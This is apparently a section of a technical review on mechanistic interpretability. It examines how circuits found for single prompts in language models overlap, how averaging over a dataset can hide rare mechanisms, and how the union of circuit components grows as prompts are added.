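Li and Subramani don't report the size of the union, but their reuse figures imply a lower bound on it. The derivation that follows is not in their paper.

Let N be the number of neurons, and let f(c) be the share of prompt circuits that contain neuron c. Each prompt circuit has 0.1N neurons, so the values of f(c) for all neurons add up to 0.1N. Reuse is the fraction of this total that belongs to neurons in the consensus circuit. Reuse of 3.9% at P = 50% therefore implies the following:

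1. Neurons in the consensus circuit account for 0.039 × 0.1N = 0.0039N of the total. Since f(c) can't exceed 1, there are at least 0.0039N of them.
2. All other neurons account for the remaining 0.0961N.
3. Each of these other neurons appears in fewer than half the circuits, so f(c) is below 0.5. There must be more than 0.0961N / 0.5 = 0.1922N of them.

The union therefore has more than 0.196N neurons, which is about twice the size of one prompt circuit. More generally, if reuse at threshold P is R, and R and P are both below 1,

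union size / prompt-circuit size > (1 − R) / P + R.

For heads and blocks with 88.6% reuse, the same formula gives a union at least 1.11 times the size of one prompt's circuit.

This is only a lower bound, and the true union of neurons may be far larger. For the union to be close to the bound, almost every neuron outside the consensus circuit would have to appear in nearly half of the prompt circuits. If each appeared in a tenth of them instead, there would be 0.961N such neurons, and the union would include nearly every neuron in the model's MLP blocks. Reuse would be 3.9% in both cases. At K = 10%, the whole model is ten times the size of a prompt circuit, so the reuse figure alone is consistent with a union anywhere from about two to ten times that size.

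The published reuse figures may be the size of the consensus circuit divided by the size of a prompt circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the average consensus circuit has 2,242 neurons, which is 9.4% of the size of a prompt circuit, and the reported mean reuse is also 9.4%. Under the formula for reuse, these could be equal only if every consensus neuron appeared in every prompt circuit, and the near-zero reuse at P = 85% rules that out. If the published figures are ratios of circuit sizes, 3.9% is an upper bound on reuse.

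This wouldn't weaken the bound, since lower reuse raises it slightly, to 2 at most. For heads and blocks, the published figures at stricter thresholds suggest a corrected value of roughly 70% to 85% instead of 88.6%, which would still contrast with neurons.

### The same heads can carry different signals

Two prompts may use the same head in different ways. Franco and colleagues investigate this with ACC++, a method that traces which information made each head attend where it did.

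A head attends from one token position to another, and the strength of this attention depends on the vectors at both. Call the vector at the position that attends x, and the vector at the position it attends to y. The head's score for the pair is xᵀΩy, where Ω is a matrix that comes from the head's weights. A standard decomposition of Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ, turns the score into a sum:

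score = Σₖ σₖ · (uₖ · x) · (vₖ · y).

Each pair of directions works like a channel. The score rises if an earlier component has written something along uₖ at one position and another has written something along vₖ at the other, with matching signs. The head then converts its scores for all available positions into attention weights that add up to 1. ACC++ works backwards from the answer:

1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer, and list the pairs of positions between which the heads among them attend strongly.
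2. For one such pair, split x into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the directions uₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest contribution, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit.
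5. Do the same for y with the directions vₖ, and then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent the signals.

On IOI, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 15 positions, this is about 0.17. The threshold applies to attention weights and does not fix the number of components, so circuit size is a result here, unlike in the experiments with a fixed K.

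The circuits ACC++ finds for single IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method. Gemma 2 2B is a much larger model, but its IOI circuits are similar in size, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Gemma's circuits average only 8 nodes and 7 edges. A node is a component at a particular token position, so a circuit has fewer distinct heads and blocks than nodes. The circuits leave out part of the computation, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

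To compare circuits across prompts, they traced 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 different wordings. The person who will receive the object comes first in the opening clause in half of the prompts, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and second in the rest. They represented each circuit as a set of edges, each labeled with the direction it used, and grouped circuits that had a high overlap.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters based on the wording. In Gemma 2 2B, they separated only weakly by the order of the names. So even a difference between prompts that seems trivial to a reader can change the circuit, and which difference matters depends on the model.

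The two GPT-2 clusters still share many heads, including head 9 in layer 9, which Wang and colleagues had identified as a head that copies the right name to the output. Franco and colleagues compared the signals this head receives in a typical circuit from each cluster. The signals from the attending token pointed in partly opposite directions, and those from the token it attends to were nearly unrelated.

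When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 responds to that signal. When the right name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, so head 9 uses more general cues about sentence structure instead. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals from examples of text where each signal is strong, so the descriptions are suggestive at best, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on them.

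Different heads can also receive nearly the same signal. This happens with a layer 3 head in one cluster and a layer 4 head in the other. Someone counting heads would add both to the union, although they may be doing the same job.

Comparing languages gives a similar result. Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and blocks. But when the comparison included the signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma 2 2B, they grouped by language alone.

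Circuits for closely related languages were also more alike. In mGPT, circuit distance had correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 with two measures of linguistic distance. These correlations are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs. The result that languages share components more than signals is more convincing because it appears in both models.

### The attribution method and training change the overlap

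The choice of attribution method affects which components recur. For the same task and model, the consensus circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produce have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. The two methods' circuits for one task overlap less than EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks. On individual prompts, the two methods' rankings of heads and blocks have a mean correlation of 0.36.

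Much of the disagreement at the coarse level may come from MLP blocks, which EAP-IG favors more strongly than RelP does. This difference could also explain why the mean necessity of RelP's circuits is only 0.11. If RelP leaves important blocks out of the consensus circuit, the random control set can include them and do similar damage. The two methods match somewhat better on Addition, the only task where their neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.3 (0.32 to 0.43, depending on the model).

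It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one list of recurring components as the model's real circuit. Both methods find the contrast between coarse and fine components, so that result is more robust.

Overlap can also fall as a model trains. Li and Subramani traced heads and blocks at ten points in OLMo 2 1B's training, using EAP-IG and 500 prompts per task. With K = 10% and a strict threshold of P = 95%, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI, 7% to 19% on Addition, and at most 15% on the other tasks.

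Early in training, the model's accuracy on most of these tasks was close to chance, so the high reuse can't come from a shared method of solving them. Perhaps a model that has learned little processes most prompts the same way. In the final phase of training, on curated data, reuse on CopyColors rose to 30–33% as accuracy improved, but reuse on IOI fell to 7%.

This decline is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits generally shrank during training. In Pythia-1B, the number of subject neurons needed to reach their target fell from 42 to 21 between two early checkpoints, then rose to 41 before falling again. They measured how many neurons carry agreement on average, whereas reuse measures how much the circuits for individual prompts overlap, so the neuron count could fall without reuse rising.

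### Coarse components say little and fine ones rarely recur

Heads and MLP blocks recur across almost any set of prompts, including prompts from unrelated tasks, so their recurrence is weak evidence of how the model does a task. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur often enough across its prompts to describe the task as a whole. Li and Subramani conclude that neither kind of component is both shared across a task's prompts and specific to that task, and their tests of features in one model are consistent with this. They note that larger models might behave differently, because such models could have enough capacity for circuits with both properties.

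Superposition is one likely reason for the trade-off. Models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so a single block has to handle many unrelated features. Two prompts can depend on the same block for different reasons, just as GPT-2's two kinds of IOI prompt depend on the same head. The union of the blocks that such prompts need stays small even if the computation differs. Rai and colleagues argue that examples within one task can rely on different mechanisms.

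Neurons have the opposite problem, because their union can grow even when the computation stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. So for most of these tasks, whether or not the model used one algorithm, a growth curve for heads and blocks would probably flatten early, and a curve for neurons could keep rising.

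## What does one circuit averaged over a dataset hide?

Most published circuits come from scores averaged over a dataset. Averaging can hide components that matter on only a few prompts, components whose effects change sign between prompts, and whole mechanisms that the model uses on only some prompts. The circuit can still pass the usual faithfulness test, because researchers average faithfulness over the dataset too. A small averaged circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one small mechanism for the whole dataset.

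### Rare components fall below the cutoff

In an invented task, the metric is 10 on every prompt, the components' contributions are additive, and ablating all of them brings the metric to zero. On 98% of prompts, five common components contribute 2 each. On the other 2%, those five contribute only 0.2 each, and a sixth component contributes 9.

The sixth component is vital on those prompts, but its average score is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, so a component that contributed 0.2 on every prompt would rank above it. The five common components have an average faithfulness of 98.2%, so even a researcher with a target of 98% would stop at those five. On the prompts that need the sixth component, the faithfulness of that circuit is 10%.

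Now suppose every prompt needs a rare component, but not the same one. Two common components contribute 4 each on every prompt. The remaining 2 comes from one of 50 specialists, each of which acts on its own 2% of prompts and has an average score of 0.04. Adding components in order of score gives these sizes:

| Faithfulness target | Prompt-circuit size | Union size | Averaged circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
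| 80% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 52 | 27 |
| 95% | 3 | 52 | 40 |
| 100% | 3 | 52 | 52 |

At the common faithfulness target of 80%, the averaged circuit has two components and looks like a compact mechanism. At 90%, it also needs 25 of the specialists, and the choice among them is arbitrary because they all have the same average score. The larger circuit is 100% faithful on half of the prompts and 80% faithful on the other half. A sharp rise in size between two targets is a warning sign that the average may hide differences between prompts, and a researcher who reports only one target will miss it.

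### Scores cancel across prompts and positions

Averaging absolute values would stop positive and negative scores on different prompts from canceling, but it would dilute the scores of components that matter on only a few prompts just as much.

Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. Many automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is 0, so it ranks below edges with totals of 2 and 4. Totals can also mislead when no scores are negative. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, even though the first edge has the largest effect at any single position.

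To measure cancellation, the researchers ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small twice, once by adding up absolute scores, so that nothing could cancel, and once by first letting scores cancel between positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when the researchers applied one method to different subsets of the data. A similar test for the second problem gave 17.5%, compared with 3.6%. In both tests, about one in six of the top edges depends on how the method treats positions.

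Haklay and colleagues' solution is to score each edge separately at each position. To handle prompts of different lengths, they label spans of text by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They tested the method on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Their circuits matched the faithfulness of standard ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a standard circuit includes each chosen edge at every position. The method still averages over prompts, so it doesn't recover components whose effects cancel out across prompts or appear on only a few of them.

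### One circuit can cover two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether averaging can merge two mechanisms by mixing prompts from two tasks. One task was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where each prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They built three circuits for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 600 prompts each, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 5% of edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

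| Prompts used to build the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, and the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than a fully ablated model. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its scores alone would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

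The edges suggest that the mixed circuit combines the other two rather than being a third mechanism that serves both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still scores 0.92 on arithmetic, so more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges weren't needed for that score. A fixed budget of 5% evidently leaves room for a second task, and the circuit can't grow when someone adds one.

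The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while 13 of the 20 scores for single-task circuits on the wrong task were below 0.30. With a cruder attribution method, the pattern appeared in seven of nine pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. So averaging can also drop a mechanism that half the prompts use.

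They also varied the proportions in steps of 10 percentage points. When 30% of GPT-2's prompts were IOI and the rest were a copying task, the circuit's faithfulness on IOI was 88% of a dedicated IOI circuit's. At 40%, it matched the dedicated circuit. The experiment didn't include shares below 10%, so it didn't measure what happens to a mechanism used on only 2% of prompts. The researchers expect averaging to recover rare mechanisms only in part.

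### Circuits for variants of one task often fail to transfer

The more important question is whether a model can use several mechanisms for a single task, since nobody would normally build a circuit from sums and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, an IOI prompt might have three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They built a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants that changed the same property.

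A circuit transfers to another variant if it does about as well there as that variant's own circuit. To decide what counts as "about as well", they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much faithfulness varied by chance. The results for 136 pairs, from three models, were:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
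| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But about three quarters of all pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

The one-way results are hard to interpret because one variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might partly overlap. For instance, in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scores 0.93. But the last box's circuit does better on questions about the first box than the first box's own circuit does. Finding the last box may take everything needed to find the first, and more.

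A simpler explanation for some one-way results is that one of the circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for the six other list lengths score from 0.82 to 1.55 on those prompts. On the prompts for each other length, the three-object circuit does much worse than that length's own circuit. This one weak circuit accounts for six of the 86 one-way results, whether or not the model handles lists of three in a special way.

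The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Four are from IOI, including the change from names to letters, where transfer failed in all three models. The other three involve the last of eight boxes. These failures are still much milder than those between unrelated tasks. The lowest score for a transferred circuit is 0.39, and one pair counts as a failure with a score of 0.92 where the dedicated circuit gets 0.98. The threshold also doesn't account for noise between repeated extractions, so the closest cases could come out differently if the extraction were repeated. In most of the seven pairs, the two variants probably share much of their mechanism and differ in some important part.

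### Grouping prompts before averaging

If a dataset might contain several mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the prompts first and build a separate circuit for each group. Rai and colleagues do this without telling the algorithm which task or variant a prompt comes from:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score, and record only which edges are in the set.
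3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Average the scores within each group and build a circuit in the usual way.

As a control, they built circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

On mixtures of different tasks, every group the method formed in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits for the copying groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. The circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

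Results within a task were less clear. For all seven pairs that transfer in neither direction, the algorithm put the two variants mostly into different groups. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of these pairs, and the split was weaker in a fifth. Random groups produced a split in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the algorithm's groups weren't consistently better than random ones at separating prompts by which circuit worked on them.

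The groups don't simply follow the wording of the prompts. For example, the algorithm didn't separate lists with commas from lists with periods. But on mixtures of two or three variants, the automatic rule typically produced about ten groups, so the researchers set the number to match the variants they had written. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know that number, so the count of groups is not yet a usable estimate of how many mechanisms a task contains.

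### Good averages can hide failures on single prompts

Researchers can also test the averaged circuit one prompt at a time. Two papers from 2024 did this for the best-known circuits and found large failures.

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues recovers 87% of GPT-2's logit difference on average, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that recovery varies widely between prompts. Recovery for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. Recovery was also higher when the correct name came second in the opening clause than when it came first.

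Even the average depends on whether we divide before or after averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. For the IOI circuit, dividing first also gave a substantially higher figure than the original method, which averages first.

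In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases. They measured the gap between the circuit's predictions and the model's with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the activity for everything outside the circuit:

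| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit matches the model worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". Many of the other bad cases involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. If so, they are the kind of rarely active component that averaging over a dataset drops.

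This was a deliberately harsh test, because the corrupted prompts could differ in place and object as well as in names. When only the names differed, the average divergence was lower, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The circuit for later years did much better, and its top answer still matched the model's in its ten worst cases.

By their calculation, about 1,050 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile of the divergence from above with 95% confidence. If a circuit fails badly on 2% of prompts, those failures lie above the 98th percentile, so this test should reveal them even if they barely change the mean.

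Testing a circuit on a sample still can't rule out failures on untested inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require proof that the outputs of the circuit and the model differ by at most δ for every input within a distance ε of some chosen inputs. To get this proof, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and run verification software on it. In their experiments on image models, circuits found by sampling stopped being faithful after even tiny changes to the input.

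This kind of guarantee is much stronger than an average, but it covers only the chosen inputs and the regions around them. It also suits images better than text, because a slightly changed image is still an image, while different prompts differ by at least one token. The region around a prompt may therefore contain no other prompts.

### Some tasks do reuse one circuit

Averaging does little harm if every prompt uses the same mechanism, and some tasks seem to come close. Rai and colleagues tested variants of a sequence-completion task, in which the model has to supply the next name in a repeated list. Circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants. Rewording a sum also made little difference. Circuits for three phrasings, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", all scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts.

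*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar result for copying tokens. Circuits built from rare tokens had different edges from those built from common tokens, but each kind worked on the other's prompts. A single circuit may be unusually likely to work for copying, since the operation is the same for every token.

Older work also found evidence of reuse for IOI. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave GPT-2 small IOI prompts with "Mary was happy" inserted just before John gives away the drink. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as finding the repeated name and choosing the other one. That procedure should fail here because both names appear twice, but the model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The circuit for these prompts used all 26 of the original heads and added only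 10 edges to the original 110. Prompts with a third "Mary" required 20 extra edges.

The original circuit, without the extra edges, had misleadingly high faithfulness. It scored 1.285 on the first kind of prompt and 2.586 on the second, which means it did better than the full model. Ablation had removed the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates, so those heads could respond only to the repeated "John", and this helped the circuit get the right answer. With the extra edges, faithfulness fell to 0.765 and 0.778.

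Rai and colleagues included nearly the same change in one of their IOI variants, which adds a sentence about Mary talking on the phone. In GPT-2, the ordinary IOI circuit transferred to these longer prompts, which agrees with the finding of reuse. The circuit for the longer prompts didn't transfer back. It scored 0.55 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary circuit.

Heads tend to recur even across unrelated tasks, so the reuse of all 26 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nainani and colleagues also found that the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John". They traced this partly to a head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The overall logit difference was roughly the average of the differences for the two name orders.

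## How fast does the union grow as prompts are added?

The union grows fastest over the first few prompts. How soon it levels off depends on how many components matter on only a few prompts. A short formula gives the union's expected size, and researchers have measured similar curves for image classifiers and for active neurons in language models. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a curve for single-prompt circuits in language models.

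### The expected size of the union

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from a large pool. Let p be the share of prompts in the pool whose circuits contain a given component. The chance that one random circuit lacks the component is 1 − p, and the chance that all n circuits lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The component is therefore in the union with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities over all components gives the expected union size:

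U(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

In an invented model, 20 components appear in every prompt circuit and another 1,000 each appear in 2% of them. The average circuit has 20 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 40 components. With ten prompts, each rare component has an 18.3% chance of being in the union, so the union has about 20 + 183 = 203 components. With 100 prompts, the chance is 86.7% and the union has about 887 components, out of a maximum of 1,020.

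The next prompt adds a component only if its circuit contains that component and none of the first n circuits did. The expected number of new components is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. In the example, the second prompt adds 19.6 components on average, the 11th adds 16.3, and the 101st adds 2.7. No term in this sum can rise with n, so the expected curve never gets steeper. Almost any model and dataset would produce a fast rise followed by slower growth, so we learn little about the model from this shape.

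The formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but components don't have to appear independently of one another. For instance, the 1,000 rare components might come in 50 bundles of 20, with each prompt using exactly one bundle. Each component would still appear in 2% of circuits, so the expected curve would be the same, though any single curve would climb in steps of 20.

The union's growth from one prompt to two depends only on how much pairs of circuits overlap. Two random circuits share Σ p² components on average, so U(2) = 2 · U(1) − Σ p². In the example, they share 20.4 components and U(2) is 59.6. Later points depend on finer details of how p varies between components, so pairwise overlap can't determine them.

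### Rare components and power laws

Real components are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. One alternative is a power law, where the number of components with p above a small value x is proportional to x^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1. After n prompts, the union contains most components with p well above 1/n and few with p well below it. The number with p above 1/n is proportional to n^α, and so, approximately, is the union:

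U(n) ≈ constant · n^α.

If α is 1/2, the union doubles each time the number of prompts quadruples. The number of different words in a text grows in a similar way as the text gets longer, because most words are rare.

The next table compares three invented models. In each, 20 components appear in every circuit, and the average circuit has about 40 components. The first is the model above. The second has 10,000 rare components that each appear in 0.2% of circuits. In the third, the rare components follow a power law with α = 1/2. If we rank all components from most to least common, each component with rank r above 20 appears in a fraction (20/r)² of circuits.

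| Prompts | 1,000 components at 2% | 10,000 components at 0.2% | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 203 | 218 | 113 |
| 100 | 887 | 1,834 | 354 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 8,669 | 1,121 |
| 10,000 | 1,020 | 10,020 | 3,544 |

After ten prompts, the unions in the first two models are almost the same size, although one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other. The power-law union grows slowest at first, because many of its rare components appear on enough prompts to repeat early. But it overtakes the first model's union somewhere between 100 and 1,000 prompts and is still growing at 10,000. So a model with the smaller union on 100 prompts may well have the larger one on 1,000.

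Power-law growth has to stop eventually, since a model has a finite number of components. Other curves can also easily be mistaken for a power law. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope α. The second model's curve is also nearly straight between 10 and 100 prompts, with a slope of about 0.92, and then it flattens. A straight stretch is good evidence of a power law only if it covers a wide range of n.

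### Prompt order and dataset breadth

For a fixed set of prompts, the order in which they are added changes the union's growth curve but not its final size. Suppose four prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. In this order, the union sizes are 3, 3, 4, 5. If one of the duplicates comes last, they are 3, 4, 5, 5, and the curve appears to have leveled off.

This matters because researchers often generate prompts one template at a time. For example, Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's IOI circuits cluster by name order. A researcher who traced all the prompts with one order before the other would therefore probably see the union level off and then grow again.

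The remedy is to average over all possible orders, which doesn't require any actual shuffling. If k of the N prompt circuits contain a component, the average union size for n of those prompts is

Σ [1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)],

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n prompts from N. For the four prompts above, this gives 3, 3.83, 4.5 and 5.

Averaging can't remove the effect of dataset breadth, because p is a share of the prompts in a particular dataset. Suppose we widen the first model's dataset so that half the prompts come from a second task, which uses the same 20 common components but a different set of 1,000 rare ones. Each of the 2,000 rare components now appears in 1% of circuits. The union for one prompt is still about 40 components, and the union for ten rises only from 203 to 211. For 100 prompts, the union is 45% larger than before, at 1,288, and the ceiling nearly doubles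 to 2,020.

A growth curve therefore describes a model and a dataset together. A dataset for "addition" could contain only two-digit sums in one template, or it could also include word problems and sums written out in French. There may be no neutral way to choose between them. Grouping prompts by mechanism doesn't fully solve this because, as Rai and colleagues note, someone then has to work out what each group represents.

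### Effective paths in image classifiers

The earliest of these curves comes from image classifiers. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced an "effective path" for each image and then merged the paths. A path is a set of neurons and the connections between them:

1. Start at the output neuron for the class that the network predicts.
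2. Rank the neuron's inputs by their contribution, which is the activity of the earlier neuron multiplied by the weight of the connection.
3. Keep the fewest inputs that together supply at least half of the neuron's value.
4. Do the same for every neuron kept, and continue back to the image.

When the researchers merged the paths of all the training images, the union contained 13.8% of connections in LeNet-5, 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. This is a lot of reuse, given that ImageNet, the standard collection for such networks, has over a million training images. Requiring paths to account for more than half of each neuron's value would presumably give larger unions.

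For ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues also plotted the size of the union as they added ImageNet's classes one at a time. Each class path was itself the union over all correctly classified training images of that class, so the curve shows growth per class, not per image. The union grew rapidly at first and much more slowly after about 50 classes. They attribute the slowdown to ImageNet having around 100 basic categories, because classes in the same category share more of their paths.

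That explanation is plausible, but the curve alone is weak evidence for it, since expected union curves slow down whether or not it is true. A better test would merge the classes in random order and then category by category. If categories matter, the second curve should have a visible step at the start of each new category.

The evidence from LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, is more informative. The class paths for two different digits have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. If the two paths are the same size, adding the second digit enlarges the union by a third. Qiu and colleagues also examined test images that had not been used to build the class paths. For nearly all of these images, all or almost all of the image's path lay inside the path of its predicted class. The curve for a single digit must therefore be close to flat by the end of the training set,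 even though the class path is far larger than the path of any one image.

This flatness applies only to ordinary images. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to make the network misclassify them, and their paths usually included connections from outside the class path. But the researchers compared these paths with the path of the wrong digit the network had predicted, so some of those connections may belong to the right digit's path.

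In the one causal check that Qiu and colleagues ran, accuracy dropped as soon as they began deactivating parts of the merged path. This suggests that the network needs some of the connections in the union, but not that it needs all of them.

### Active neurons against a random baseline

The language-model curves come mostly from engineers trying to make models faster. Many of these models use ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, so most of their neurons output exactly zero on any given token, and a computer can skip them. When it processes several texts at once, it can skip only the neurons that output zero for all of them, so the speedup depends on the size of the union.

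In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) tracked which neurons were active in OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, as it processed passages from Wikipedia. About 3% of its neurons are active on a typical token. After 150 tokens, an average of about 50% had never been active.

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the share of neurons still unused as tokens are added with a random baseline. If a share s of neurons is inactive on a typical token, and every token activates a random set, then a share sᵗ will still be unused after t tokens. If s is 97%, only about 1% of neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens. They plotted the baseline for two layers over 256 tokens, and in both layers more neurons stayed unused in the real model than in the baseline.

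The baseline is the formula for U(n) with the same p for every neuron. This gives the highest possible expected union for a given number of neurons and average number active per token, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rises more slowly as p increases. Moving probability from one neuron to a more common one therefore lowers the expected union.

A curve below the baseline can mean that some neurons are used much more often than others. It can also mean that the tokens aren't independent. Consecutive tokens from one article certainly aren't, because an article about a naval battle, for example, will keep activating the same neurons for ships and dates.

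### Tokens, texts and batches

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, help to separate these explanations by measuring the union at three scales. They trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons in each MLP block. For each layer, they recorded the share of neurons active on an average token, at least once in a 512-token text, and at least once in a batch of 16 such texts:

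| Layer | One token | One text | 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

If each token activated a random set of neurons, a 512-token text would use practically every neuron in every layer. Real texts leave 28% to 49% unused in layers 1 to 5. Different texts should be much closer to independent draws than neighboring tokens are, so the last column is a cleaner test. In layer 4, one text uses about half of the neurons. Sixteen random sets of that size would leave almost none unused, but the real texts left 14% unused. Repetition within a text therefore can't fully explain the unused neurons, and some neurons must be much more widely useful than others.

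The curves for different layers also cross. Layer 4 has the fewest active neurons on a single token but the second most over a batch, and layer 2 goes from the most to the second fewest. So the number of neurons active on one token is a poor predictor of the size of the union, at least in this model.

The union in layer 0 barely grows between one text and 16, because most of the layer's neurons shut off during training. Wild and Anderson tested whether the model could still use inactive neurons like these. Early in training, they identified the neurons that were inactive throughout one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero from then on. Accuracy did not change by a statistically detectable amount. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. A neuron's absence from the union of a large batch is therefore fairly good evidence that the model doesn't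 need it.

### How often individual neurons are active

Researchers can also measure p directly. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted how often each neuron in the first layer of T5-Base, a Google language model, was active over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons were active about half the time. About 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and 99% were active on more than 1%. Even the least active neuron was active on about one token in 100,000. The other layers looked similar.

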